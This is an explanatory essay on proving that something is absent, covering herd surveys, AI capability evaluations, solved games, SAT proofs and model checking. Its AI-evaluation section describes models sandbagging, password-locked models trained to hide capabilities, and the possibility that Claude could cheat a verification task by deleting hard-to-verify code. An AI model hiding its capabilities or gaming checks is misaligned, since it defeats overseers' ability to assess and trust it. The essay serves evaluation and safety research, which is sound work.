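If 991 of the 1,000 animals test negative, the survey proves that the disease is absent, because the nine untested animals cannot include ten infected ones. This depends on the premise that the disease, if present, has infected at least ten animals. If it might have infected only one, 95% confidence requires testing 950 animals, and proof requires testing all 1,000.

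The calculation also assumes that the vets pick animals at random. If the farmer brings out the healthiest-looking ones, 258 clean tests mean much less.

The calculation also assumes a perfect test. In an example from APHIS, using a testing procedure that detects 86% of infected animals raises the required sample from 258 to 300. Even testing every animal may not provide the desired confidence. If only one animal is infected, testing the whole herd with that procedure has an 86% chance of finding it. An online calculator from Ausvet, an animal health consultancy, displays "n>N" when testing the whole herd would not be enough.

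Finally, the herd has to stay closed. A clean result covers only the animals present on the day of the test, and one new cow could bring the disease in.

### Why an AI model's failure is weak evidence

To test whether an AI model has a dangerous capability, evaluators try to get it to perform as well as it can, which they call elicitation. If the model still fails, they may conclude that it lacks the capability. But unlike a vet, who has a list of the animals, they usually cannot calculate d, because nobody has a list of all the prompts, tools and procedures that might get a model to succeed. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers discover a model's capabilities after training it instead of specifying them beforehand.

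If the evaluators started at p = 0.5 and know only that d is between 0.1 and 0.9, the probability that the capability is absent could be anywhere from 0.53 to 0.91. If they cannot rule out that d is close to 0, their failure to find the capability may be almost no evidence that it is absent.

Differences between evaluators suggest that d is sometimes low. A forum post, *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, compares scores on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Anthropic got 0.21 from its model Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 from the newer Sonnet 3.7. The research organisation METR had already got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6, so better elicitation made ten times as much difference as the newer model. The post also reports that outside researchers repeated some of Meta's cyber tests and raised performance on one set from 5% to 100%. It accepts that Meta's model was not dangerous,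 but Meta's tests were weak evidence for that conclusion because they could easily have missed a danger.

According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), a claim about what a model can do describes only a test configuration unless it also states how the evaluators elicited the capability. In a passage quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI treats any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on a model's capabilities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests are not yet enough to rule out a given harmful capability.

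### Safety cases that argue from inability

Developers still have to decide whether to release a model. One way to justify the decision is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. An inability argument is a safety case that claims the model could not do the harmful thing even without any safeguards. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out such an argument for cyberattacks:

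1. Identify the ways the model could cause harm, starting with those that require the least skill. For example, the model might help someone without cyber expertise find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure as well as an apprentice in cybersecurity could.
2. Choose proxy tasks, which are tests that stand in for the real attack. The template uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text.
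3. Set a threshold by measuring how well people at each skill level do on these tasks.
4. Test the model and show that it stays below the threshold.
5. Show that the testers did not under-elicit, meaning that they did not get less from the model than it can do.

A mistake at any step can lower d. If a dangerous model has a 90% chance of being able to pass the proxy tasks, and the evaluators have a 90% chance of getting it to pass when it can, then d is only 0.81.

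For the last step, Goemans and colleagues consider two explanations of under-elicitation. The evaluators may not have tried hard enough, or the model may be sandbagging, deliberately doing worse than it can. In their template, they assume without offering evidence that these cover all the key sources. They also do not claim that tests can anticipate new kinds of attack, so the template requires developers to watch for such attacks after release. They describe uncertainty about whether an analysis is complete as perhaps the core challenge for such safety cases.

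*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gives a checklist of ways an inability argument can fail. One is circularity, as when evaluators design a test by assuming that AI systems lack the ability it is meant to detect. In the checklist, the paper also recommends that developers reconsider their confidence if similar methods have previously failed to draw out the full extent of a capability.

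Even a perfect search cannot support the argument that a model lacks a dangerous capability if the model has it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that developers will eventually have to argue instead that their models will not use dangerous capabilities to cause unacceptable harm. In 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. A model can reach that threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help.

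### How evaluators improve the search

*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes several methods for improving a model's performance. Evaluators can write prompts that encourage the model to break a task into parts, give it tools such as a command line, or generate many answers and keep the best. They can also place the model in an agent scaffold, a program that guides it through repeated steps, or have several copies criticise each other's work. According to AISI, research indicates that such methods can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

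Evaluators can also fine-tune the model by training it further on examples of the task. This may expose a sandbagging model, but it can fail to reveal an ability even when the model isn't sandbagging. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that a model may do better with an inhuman strategy than by imitating human demonstrations, or may need more examples than the evaluators have.

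One way to estimate d is to hide something and see whether the search finds it. *The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, trains models to hide capabilities unless given a password, then tests whether elicitation methods can bring them out without it. The resulting success rate is for capabilities hidden on purpose, and those that arise in ordinary training may be easier or harder to find.

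### What larger budgets revealed in 2026

Evaluators usually limit how many tokens, or short pieces of text, a model may process during a task. In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular reported the results of raising such limits on cyber tasks. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as unsolved. An ordinary attacker could afford the larger budget, since the average run cost about $10.

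AISI itself had been tracking progress in cyber capabilities with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. It measured each model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours when the limit was raised to 50 million tokens. AISI already knew that the lower limit understated what models could do, but kept it so that results would remain comparable over time, as its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains. That is reasonable for measuring a trend, but a failure under the limit is poor evidence that a model lacks a capability.

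A larger budget does not always help. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested models on seven benchmarks and found that larger budgets greatly improved scores in cybersecurity and mathematics. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget. If a score is still rising when the test stops, the model can probably do better. A score that has levelled off gives evaluators some reason to think that more tokens alone would not help, though McFadyen and colleagues warn that a different set-up might still raise it.

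When a model fails an evaluation, the result also applies only to the version tested, much as a clean herd survey covers only the animals present that day. No model had completed Cooling Tower, one of AISI's two simulated networks for practising cyberattacks, until AISI received a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. That version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

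## Exhaustive search: solved games and computer proofs of non-existence

The rules of a board game determine every position that can arise in it, whereas nobody can list every way of getting an AI model to reveal an ability. Because the game's positions form a closed domain, a search can in principle cover all of them. If a search does so without finding what it was looking for, that proves the game doesn't contain it.

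### What it means to solve a game

Solving a game means working out whether the first player wins, loses or draws when neither player makes a mistake. A game is ultra-weakly solved if someone has proved the result from the starting position, even if nobody knows how to achieve it. It is weakly solved if someone has also found a strategy that achieves it from the start, and strongly solved if the result is known for every position that can arise.

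A strategy is a complete plan, with a move for every situation the player might face. "Black has no winning strategy" is therefore a negative existential claim about a vast number of plans, but proving it does not require examining them one by one. If White has a strategy that never loses, Black cannot have one that always wins, because if the two were played against each other, Black would have to both win and not win. A proof that a game is a draw shows that each player has a strategy that never loses, and therefore that neither has one that always wins.

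Sometimes a short argument can prove that a player has no winning strategy. In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a board, each trying to connect two opposite sides, and exactly one of them always succeeds. Suppose the second player had a winning strategy. The first player could put a stone anywhere and then follow that strategy as if moving second, since an extra stone never hurts in Hex. Both players would then win, which is impossible. So the second player has no winning strategy, and the first player must have one, though the argument doesn't show what it is. For most games nobody has found an argument like this, so a proof requires a search.

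### How a search can skip positions and still be exhaustive

One method is to work backwards from the end of the game. Suppose two players take turns removing one or two coins from a pile, and whoever takes the last coin wins.

- With no coins left, the player to move has already lost.
- With one or two coins, the player to move takes them all and wins.
- With three coins, either move leaves the opponent one or two, so the player to move loses.
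- With four or five coins, the player to move can leave three and win.
- With six coins, either move leaves four or five, so the player to move loses.

So the first player has no winning strategy in a game that starts with six coins. There are 13 ways to play that game from start to finish but only seven positions, and backward analysis evaluates each position once.

The other main method, alpha-beta pruning, works forwards and skips moves that cannot affect the result. Suppose you can play A, B or C, your opponent has three replies to each, and the game then ends. The table lists the results from your point of view, in the order you examine them.

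| Your move | After reply 1 | After reply 2 | After reply 3 | What the move is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Draw | Win | Draw | A draw |
| B | Loss | Skipped | Skipped | A loss |
| C | Draw | Skipped | Skipped | At most a draw |

A is worth a draw, since your opponent will not choose the reply that lets you win. After B, your opponent has a reply that beats you, so the other two replies don't matter. After C, your opponent can hold you to a draw, so C cannot be better than A. You have examined only five of the nine endings, but the game is a draw whatever the other four are. The search is still exhaustive, because an argument covers the endings it skips.

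How much you can skip depends on the order in which you examine the moves. If you had started with B and left the losing reply until last, you would have had to examine all three of B's endings. With b possible moves at each turn and d turns, there are b^d lines of play, and in the best case alpha-beta pruning examines only about b^(d/2) of them. A program therefore tries the most promising moves first. If it guesses badly, the search takes longer, but the result is still correct.

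### Checkers and Othello

Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007), in *Checkers Is Solved*, used both methods to prove that checkers is a draw. The game has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions. Working backwards, they found the result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, about 3.9 × 10¹³ positions. They then searched forwards from the start, through roughly another 10¹⁴ positions, until the lines of play reached positions they had already solved. In total, they examined about one in every 3.6 million positions in the game.

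To prove that one of Black's opening moves leads to a draw, Schaeffer and colleagues had to show that neither side could force a win after it. One good reply for White was enough to show that Black could not. To show that White could not, they had to go through all seven of White's replies.

The project began in 1989 and used more than 200 processors at its peak in 1992. It halted in 1996, after seven years of work on the positions with up to eight pieces, because the rest was still too hard. When it restarted in 2001, newer computers repeated that work in a month.

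Othello is much larger, with about 10²⁸ positions. Players take turns placing stones on a board of 64 squares, turning over the opponent's stones that they trap in a line, and whoever has more stones at the end wins. Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, proved that this game is a draw too:

1. Takizawa listed the positions with 50 empty squares, which arise ten moves into the game. There were 2,958,551, counting mirror images and rotations as the same position and leaving out those in which the player to move has no legal move.
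2. Edax, an existing Othello program, estimated the result of each, usually in ten seconds.
3. Using these estimates, Takizawa chose 2,587 positions and predicted their results, so that if all the predictions were correct, the whole game had to be a draw.
4. To prove the predictions, Takizawa used a modified version of Edax to solve about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares.

All the predictions were correct. Edax searched about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions, or one in every 6.6 billion in the game. Takizawa ran the search on a supercomputer owned by his employer, Preferred Networks. At the speed he reports, a single three-gigahertz processor core would have needed about 1,300 years.

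The estimates helped Takizawa decide what to prove, but they are not part of the proof. Much of the computing time went on positions that Edax had already rated as clearly won or lost. Takizawa points out that the game can't be called solved while such positions remain unproved, however lopsided they look.

### What these solutions leave unproved

Both games are only weakly solved. Neither player can force a win from the starting position, but most other positions have no proved result. If the opponent makes a losing mistake, Takizawa's program will still not lose, but it may only draw. Similarly, the checkers proof does not always show how to win after such a mistake.

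Chess has somewhere between 10⁴⁰ and 10⁵⁰ positions, and nobody has solved it even weakly. Its endings are another matter, because backward analysis can solve them strongly. In 2018 Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man completed free tables of the results of all positions with up to seven pieces, including the kings, an achievement that revoof announced in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. (The tables ignore castling, which is rarely still possible by then.)

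The free chess site Lichess added part of the eight-piece tables in February 2026. According to Lichess' *Op1*, this part takes up 63 tebibytes and covers positions in which at least one white pawn and one black pawn stand in each other's way. These positions make up 1.3% of the 3.8 × 10¹⁶ legal eight-piece positions, but about half of those that players reach. Lichess considers the full eight-piece tables infeasible for now.

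The tables can prove negatives that experts have struggled with. In one game from the 1984 world championship match between Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov, analysts took about thirty years to establish convincingly that Black had only one drawing move in a certain position, which the tables confirm.

Leaving out even unlikely moves can make the tables wrong. A pawn that reaches the far side of the board can become a queen, rook, bishop or knight, and players nearly always choose a queen. For one type of ending, ignoring the other three choices would cut the number of eight-piece endings to solve from 175 to 8. But sometimes a player has to choose another piece, so Lichess warns that some of the results would be wrong.

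### A proof that filled 200 terabytes

Computers can also search for mathematical objects. Suppose you want to colour every positive whole number red or blue so that no three numbers a, b and c with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. For example, 3, 4 and 5 must not all be red, since 3² + 4² = 5². *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) proved that no such colouring exists.

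A finite search was enough to rule out a working colouring of the infinitely many whole numbers. Any such colouring would include a working colouring of the numbers from 1 to 7,825, and Heule and colleagues proved that none exists. They also found a colouring that works up to 7,824, a witness that a computer can check in a second.

There are 2⁷⁸²⁵ ways to colour the numbers up to 7,825, which is a number with 2,356 digits. Heule and colleagues proved that none of them works in several steps:

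1. They wrote the problem as a logical formula, with a true-or-false variable for the colour of each number. For each triple, the formula requires that the numbers are not all red and not all blue.
2. They simplified the formula. If a number belongs to only one triple, you can colour it last and choose whichever colour keeps the triple mixed, so you can ignore that triple. Repeating this left 3,745 numbers to colour.
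3. They made the number 2,520 one particular colour. This loses nothing, because swapping red and blue everywhere turns one successful colouring into another.
4. They split the problem into a million cases, each of which fixed the colours of between 12 and 49 numbers.
5. They used a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true, to show that every case led to a contradiction.
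6. They checked that the million cases covered every possible colouring.

The solver did not have to try every colouring. If 3 and 4 are red, then 5 must be blue. If 12 is blue as well, then 13 must be red, since 5² + 12² = 13². The solver follows such consequences until some number can be neither red nor blue. If the colours of 30 numbers lead to a contradiction, the solver can rule out all 2⁷⁷⁹⁵ colourings that give those numbers the same colours.

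The search took about two days on 800 processor cores, and the full proof is almost 200 terabytes. That was too large to share, so Heule and colleagues published a 68-gigabyte file from which anyone can regenerate the proof in about 13,000 hours of processor time.

In every colouring that works up to 7,824, the numbers 5,180 and 5,865 have one colour, and 625 and 7,800 have the other. But 5180² + 5865² and 625² + 7800² both equal 7825², so 7,825 cannot have either colour. This short argument explains only part of the failure at 7,825, because it relies on the computer search for its claim about every colouring that works up to 7,824.

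### Why proofs of absence tend to be long

A certificate is a record that lets someone check an answer without trusting whoever found it. A successful colouring is itself a certificate, listing one colour for each number. A certificate that no colouring works usually has to cover every branch of a search, and there may be an enormous number of them.

Computer scientists would like to know whether this difference is unavoidable. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, and coNP is the class for which every "no" has one. A certificate is short if its length grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's size n, such as n² or n³. For example, "Can this formula be made true?" is in NP, because values for its variables that make it true are a short certificate.

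If the complexity classes NP and coNP are the same, every formula that cannot be made true has a short proof that it cannot. Most computer scientists think the classes are different, which would mean that in any proof system some of these formulas have no such short proof.

A related question is whether P equals NP, that is, whether computers can quickly answer every question whose "yes" they can quickly check. If they could, NP and coNP would be the same, since the record of a quick computation would be a short certificate for either answer. A proof that NP and coNP differ would therefore prove that P and NP differ, but the reverse need not hold. The question was still open on 28 November 2026, when *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) described it. A few days earlier, the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) put the probability that P and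 NP differ at 96% in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

Some proofs of absence are shorter than many experts expected. According to the exponential-time hypothesis, any method of deciding whether a formula with n variables can be made true needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above 0, even if each condition in the formula involves only three variables. In October 2026 OpenAI proved the hypothesis false, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains. When such a formula can't be made true, the record of a run of OpenAI's algorithm proves it. The length of these proofs therefore eventually grows more slowly than 2^(cn) for every c above 0, although the known bound on it still grows faster than any fixed power of n.

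The length of a proof also depends on the permitted methods of reasoning. If you put 11 pigeons in 10 holes, two must share a hole, and counting makes this obvious. But Go Check Yourself's *Complexity theory and proof complexity* (2026) notes that in some weak systems of logic, proofs of this principle grow exponentially with the number of pigeons. A theorem with a 200-terabyte proof may therefore also have a short one. Heule and colleagues ask whether their theorem has a proof that people could read.

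Sometimes a new idea succeeds where larger searches have stalled. One long-standing problem is how many colours you need to colour every point of a plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey proved that four are not enough by finding 1,581 points that cannot be coloured with four colours. Others reduced this to 509 points, but nobody found a set that ruled out five colours. In 2026 OpenAI ruled out five by proving that if any colouring with five colours existed, there would also be one of a more orderly kind, and that no colouring of that kind exists. Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, assumed that OpenAI had instead found a larger set of points.

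### A short proof of absence

A proof that something is missing from a complete list can be very short. The internet's Domain Name System (DNS) is a directory that translates names such as www.example.org into numerical addresses. Its security extension, DNSSEC, lets the owner of a domain sign the entries digitally so that computers can detect forgeries. But the owner can't sign a separate "no such name" message in advance for every name that someone might ask about, because there are too many.

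Instead, the owner sorts the names that do exist and signs a record for each pair of neighbours. Suppose a domain contains only the names "apple", "mango" and "plum". If someone asks for "grape", the server sends a signed record that the next name after "apple" is "mango". Since "grape" would come between them, it is not in the domain. The same record also rules out "banana", "cherry" and every other possible name between the two. (A further record may be necessary to rule out a wildcard, an entry that matches names not listed separately.)

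The proof works only if the owner sorted the list correctly. It can also become out of date. If the owner added "grape" an hour later, the old record would still pass the check until its signature expired. Each answer also reveals two names that do exist, so a stranger can collect the whole list by asking enough questions. A later version of the system makes this harder by sorting and listing scrambled forms of the names.

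### Why believe a long computation?

Nobody can check 10¹⁸ Othello positions by hand. *Othello. Solved* (Fortnow, 2023) reported the result before anyone had independently verified it. After ernest (2023) posted it on a forum for game programmers in *Othello is solved (weakly)*, one reader worried that Takizawa's change to Edax might make it overlook moves. Richard Delorme, who wrote Edax, examined the code and approved the change, which affected only the speed of the search.

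Takizawa used computers with error-correcting memory and published the software so that others could repeat the calculations. He also argues that an error would be very unlikely to change the final result. Schaeffer and colleagues say the same about checkers, since a wrong result 40 moves into the game would have to affect every earlier step to matter. This argument is good for isolated errors, such as those from a faulty memory chip, but weaker for a bug that makes a program misjudge the same kind of position every time.

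Repeating a search with new software is a better check, as the search for a projective plane of order 10 shows. A projective plane is an arrangement of points and lines in which any two points lie on exactly one line and any two lines meet at exactly one point. A plane of order n has n² + n + 1 points, with n + 1 points on each line. The smallest plane, of order 2, has seven points and seven lines of three points each. A plane of order 10 would have 111 points and 111 lines.

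Mathematicians can construct projective planes of every order from 2 to 9 except 6, which a theoretical argument rules out. For order 10, they had neither a plane nor a proof that there was none. In 1989, Clement Lam, Larry Thiel and Stanley Swiercz finished a computer search that found no such plane, and another search in 2011 also found none. But both searches used specially written programs, and neither produced a certificate.

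In *A SAT-based Resolution of Lam's Problem*, Bright, Cheung and colleagues (2020) repeated the search with SAT solvers. They also found no plane, but their intermediate results differed from those of both earlier searches. One stage of the search lists all the ways of filling in part of a 111 × 111 grid that records which points lie on which lines. In the 45 cases that remained, Lam's team had counted 639,624 ways, while Bright and colleagues counted 639,075.

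The totals are close, but the counts for individual cases differ more. In one case Lam's team counted 662 possibilities and Bright and colleagues counted 168. An overcount is harmless, because it only means the team searched some possibilities more than once. But in another case Lam's team counted 5,958 and Bright and colleagues counted 8,040. If the newer count is right, the original search may have missed about 2,000 possibilities, any of which could have led to a plane. The 2011 search had yet another total. Nobody can now find out what went wrong, because the code and data from both earlier searches are gone.

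None of the possibilities led to a plane, so the original conclusion was correct. However, the two searches had reached the same answer after covering different sets of cases.

The new count is more credible because the solvers produced proof logs. A proof log lists the conditions that a solver adds to the original formula one at a time. For each addition, a separate program checks that if the formula had a solution before, it still has one afterwards. The last condition cannot be satisfied, so the original formula has no solution. The solver can be arbitrarily complicated, because the checker will reject the log if any step is invalid.

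The logs for the hardest part of the search came to about 110 tebibytes, and checking them took about 33,000 hours of processor time, roughly twice as long as the search itself. Logs for another part, described in *Unsatisfiability Proofs for Weight 16 Codewords in Lam's Problem* (2020), take up about a terabyte.

The checker could have a bug too, but it is simple enough that programmers can prove it correct. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes how a checker that had been proved correct confirmed the result about colouring numbers. The checker took 12 minutes to confirm that the million cases covered every possibility, and about seven years of processor time to confirm that each case was impossible.

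A proof log shows only that a formula has no solution, and the formula might not describe the problem correctly. Heule and colleagues kept this risk small by generating their formula with a 19-line program, short enough to check by reading, and other researchers later formally proved the formula correct. The formulas for the projective plane are harder to check. They come from scripts that nobody has formally verified, and they rely on a 1974 theorem about what any plane of order 10 would have to contain. Bright and colleagues therefore do not call their result a completely formal proof.

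## Model checking and proofs that software lacks a fault

A program's code, like the rules of a game, determines what can happen next in each situation. A proof that the program lacks some fault has to cover every situation the program can reach. Programmers usually rely on testing, which rarely covers them all. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Donaldson (2026), who spent twelve years on proving programs correct before turning to testing, calls this an obvious fact, but it holds only when the tests leave some cases out.

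### When testing can prove absence

Suppose a function's only input is a 32-bit number. It has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible inputs, and a computer that runs ten million tests per second can try them all in about seven minutes. If every result is correct, there is no input on which the function fails.

One such function returns the absolute value of a number, so that 5 and −5 both give 5. Signed 32-bit integers range from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647, so the lowest has no positive counterpart. Java's standard function returns this negative number unchanged. A million random tests would have about a 1 in 4,300 chance of including it, but testing all 4.3 billion possible inputs is certain to include it.

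This method requires that the result depend only on the input and that the tester can recognise a wrong result. It also quickly becomes impractical as inputs get larger. A function of two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, which the same computer would take about 58,000 years to test. Many programs, such as operating systems, run indefinitely and keep receiving new input, so there is no limit to how long a test might need to be.

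### Checking every reachable state

Model checkers are programs that automatically check whether a model of a system meets its specification. The simplest kind, an explicit-state model checker, lists the system's states one by one. A state is a complete description of the system at one moment, and the state space is the set of all states the modelled system can be in.

Suppose two processes, A and B, run at the same time and share a printer. If both print at once, their pages get mixed up. At any moment each process is idle, trying (waiting to print) or critical (printing). They share a lock, a single bit that records whether the printer is free or taken. The rules are:

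- An idle process can start trying at any time.
- A trying process can become critical if the lock is free, and it takes the lock in the same step.
- A critical process can finish and become idle, and it frees the lock in the same step.

The specification is that A and B are never both critical. There are 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations of A, B and the lock, and two of them violate the specification. The model checker has to find out whether the system can get into either of them:

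1. Start a list with the initial state, in which both processes are idle and the lock is free.
2. Pick a state on the list that you have not examined yet, and check it against the specification.
3. Work out every state that one step could lead to, and add those that are not on the list already.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until you find a violation or have examined the whole list.

The list ends up with eight states:

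| State | Process A | Process B | Lock | States one step away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Idle | Idle | Free | 2, 3 |
| 2 | Trying | Idle | Free | 4, 5 |
| 3 | Idle | Trying | Free | 5, 6 |
| 4 | Critical | Idle | Taken | 1, 7 |
| 5 | Trying | Trying | Free | 7, 8 |
| 6 | Idle | Critical | Taken | 1, 8 |
| 7 | Critical | Trying | Taken | 3 |
| 8 | Trying | Critical | Taken | 2 |

Every step from these states leads to another state in the table, so the system can never reach a state outside it. No state in the table has both processes critical. This proves that A and B never print at the same time, even though the system can run forever in infinitely many ways.

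If the model checker does find a violation, it outputs the steps that led there. Suppose a process looks at the lock in one step and takes it in the next. Then this can happen:

1. A starts trying.
2. B starts trying.
3. A sees that the lock is free.
4. B sees that the lock is free.
5. A takes the lock and starts printing.
6. B takes the lock and starts printing.

These six steps are a witness, which a developer can replay to understand the bug. Someone could test the program for months without seeing the bug, because it appears only if B checks the lock in the brief moment between A's check and A's next step. When Donaldson was a student, the model checker SPIN gave him a similar sequence for a communication protocol. He notes that such a result points to a bug in either the system or the specification.

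A proof of absence also covers only the faults that the specification rules out. In the correct version of the lock, the system can cycle from state 5 to 7 to 3 and back to 5 forever, with A printing one document after another while B waits. The specification allows this, and would also allow a lock that never let anyone print. Developers who want to rule out endless waiting have to add that requirement to the specification.

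### State explosion

With n processes, the number of reachable states is easy to count. If the lock is free, each process is either idle or trying, which gives 2ⁿ states. If the lock is taken, one of the n processes is critical and each of the others is idle or trying, which gives n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ more. The total is:

2ⁿ + n × 2ⁿ⁻¹

For two processes this is 4 + 4 = 8, as in the table. For 20 it is 11,534,336, which an ordinary computer can still manage, and for 50 it is about 2.9 × 10¹⁶. Each extra process more than doubles the number of states, although the rules stay three lines long. Computer scientists call this growth state explosion, and Donaldson describes it as typical of systems with many components.

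One remedy is symbolic representation, which uses a formula to describe many states at once. For example, "either the lock is free and no process is critical, or the lock is taken and exactly one process is critical" describes all 2.9 × 10¹⁶ states of the system with 50 processes. A symbolic model checker starts with a formula for the initial state and repeatedly extends it to include the states reachable in one more step, until there are no new states to add. The formulas can become enormous too. Model checkers often store them as binary decision diagrams, and Donaldson warns that a diagram's size can vary dramatically with the order of its variables.

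Another remedy is to merge equivalent states. The processes that share the printer all follow the same rules, so only the number of them trying matters. That number can be anything from 0 to n if the lock is free, or from 0 to n − 1 if it is taken. That makes 2n + 1 cases, or 41 for 20 processes instead of more than 11 million. But most systems are less symmetrical. According to Donaldson, when the components form a ring, merging reduces the number of states only in proportion to the number of components, and it does not help in a system without symmetry.

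A model checker can also use abstraction, which means leaving out details. If the model recorded which page each process was printing, the checker could drop the page numbers, because they don't affect the lock. An abstraction is sound if it allows everything the detailed system can do, so a fault absent from the abstract version is also absent from the detailed one. But it may also allow things the detailed system cannot do. If the checker dropped the lock, any trying process could start printing in the abstract version, and the checker would report a violation that can never happen. Some model checkers use such false alarms to decide which details to put back, though Donaldson notes that this can go on forever without producing a proof.

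### Why "no fault within k steps" is weaker than "no fault"

Bounded model checking looks for a fault only in the first k steps. The checker writes a logical formula with a separate copy of the system's variables for each moment from 0 to k. The formula requires that:

- the system is in its initial state at moment 0;
- each later state follows from the one before it by a permitted step;
- both processes are critical at some moment.

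A SAT solver, the kind of program that settled the Pythagorean triples colouring problem, then looks for values that make the formula true. Any values it finds describe a run of the system that ends in a fault. If it proves that there are none, the system has no fault within k steps.

In the faulty version of the lock, the shortest route to a violation takes six steps, because each process needs three steps to start printing. A bounded check with k = 5 would correctly prove that no violation occurs within five steps, but a developer who stopped there would miss the bug. Faults in real software can take many more steps to reach. If a server counts its requests in a 16-bit number and crashes when the count passes 65,535, a check of the first 1,000 requests will miss the crash.

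A bounded check is as good as a full one if every reachable state is within k steps of the start. In the correct version of the lock, no reachable state is more than three steps from the start, so a check with k = 3 proves that a violation can never occur. With n processes, n + 1 steps are enough. But for most programs, nobody knows how many steps would be enough, or the number is far too large for the solver.

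### Proving the lock safe for any number of processes

With an invariant, checking single steps can prove a property of runs of any length. The invariant holds at the start and every step preserves it, so it holds after one step, then after two, and so on without limit.

The condition has to include something about the lock, because the specification that no two processes are critical is not enough by itself. It holds at the start, but the rules alone do not guarantee that a step preserves it. If A were critical while the lock was free, B could start printing too. A is never critical while the lock is free, but the specification does not exclude that state.

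Let c be the number of critical processes, and let L be 1 if the lock is taken and 0 if it is free. The invariant is:

c = L

The proof goes through the initial state and each of the three rules:

1. At the start, no process is critical and the lock is free, so c and L are both 0.
2. When an idle process starts trying, neither c nor L changes.
3. A trying process can become critical only if L is 0. By the invariant, c is then 0 too. After the step, both are 1.
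4. When a critical process finishes, c was at least 1 before the step. By the invariant, c equals L, which is never more than 1, so both were exactly 1. After the step, both are 0.

So c always equals L and is never more than 1, which means that two processes never print at once. The proof doesn't depend on n, so it holds for any number of processes, and it doesn't require listing the reachable states.

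Finding a suitable invariant is usually the hard part. Checking that each step preserves it is more routine, but can be laborious for a large program. Rice's theorem implies that no automatic method can find a proof for every correct program, so for a long time experts had to find many proofs by hand.

### What proofs used to cost

The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs apart. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the kernel took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify. Donaldson reports that it has 8,700 lines of C code, while the full proof development has about 200,000 lines. When the seL4 team added one feature, updating the proofs took about a person-year.

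More automatic tools also had problems. Amazon's cloud division uses Dafny, a language in which programmers write specifications and invariants next to their code and a solver tries to complete the proof. Donaldson describes reports from Amazon that code that had passed verification would stop passing after small, apparently unrelated edits. The solver could no longer find the proof, though the code was not necessarily wrong.

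Because of these difficulties, developers mostly relied on testing. Donaldson himself switched to fuzzing, running a program on large amounts of randomly generated data to see whether it fails. Fuzzing found real bugs in projects with millions of lines of code, but it could not prove that none were left.

Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* (December 2025) that AI would make proofs much cheaper. AI models often make mistakes, but these do little harm here because a proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

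### Proofs about 123 libraries

Less than a year later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described a project with the formal verification company Theorem. Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

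The researchers did not write a specification for each library. They started from the fuzz tests that developers had already written for OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continually tests open-source software. Each of these tests passes a block of data to the library and makes a few calls to it. Lim and colleagues describe how the project turned a test into a proof:

1. Software compiled the library and the test into a single program for RISC-V, a family of processors with a relatively simple set of instructions. It also added checks that make the program crash whenever it uses memory incorrectly.
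2. Another tool combined this program with mathematical models of RISC-V and of Linux, and generated the statement that the test always passes.
3. Claude wrote a proof of the statement in Rocq, a language for computer-checked proofs, and Rocq's checker accepted or rejected it.
4. If Claude found a bug, it patched the library, and the tool generated a new statement for Claude to prove.

Claude could have cheated in the last step by deleting any code that was hard to verify. To discourage this, the researchers penalised patches, rewarded Claude for proving which inputs a patch affected, and audited the changes.

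For each of 239 tests, the theorem is that the program exits normally on every input smaller than 64 MB, without a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that a programmer wrote into the code). This holds for every response the modelled operating system might give and every way it might arrange the program's memory. Since the program always exits, the theorem also rules out endless loops on those inputs.

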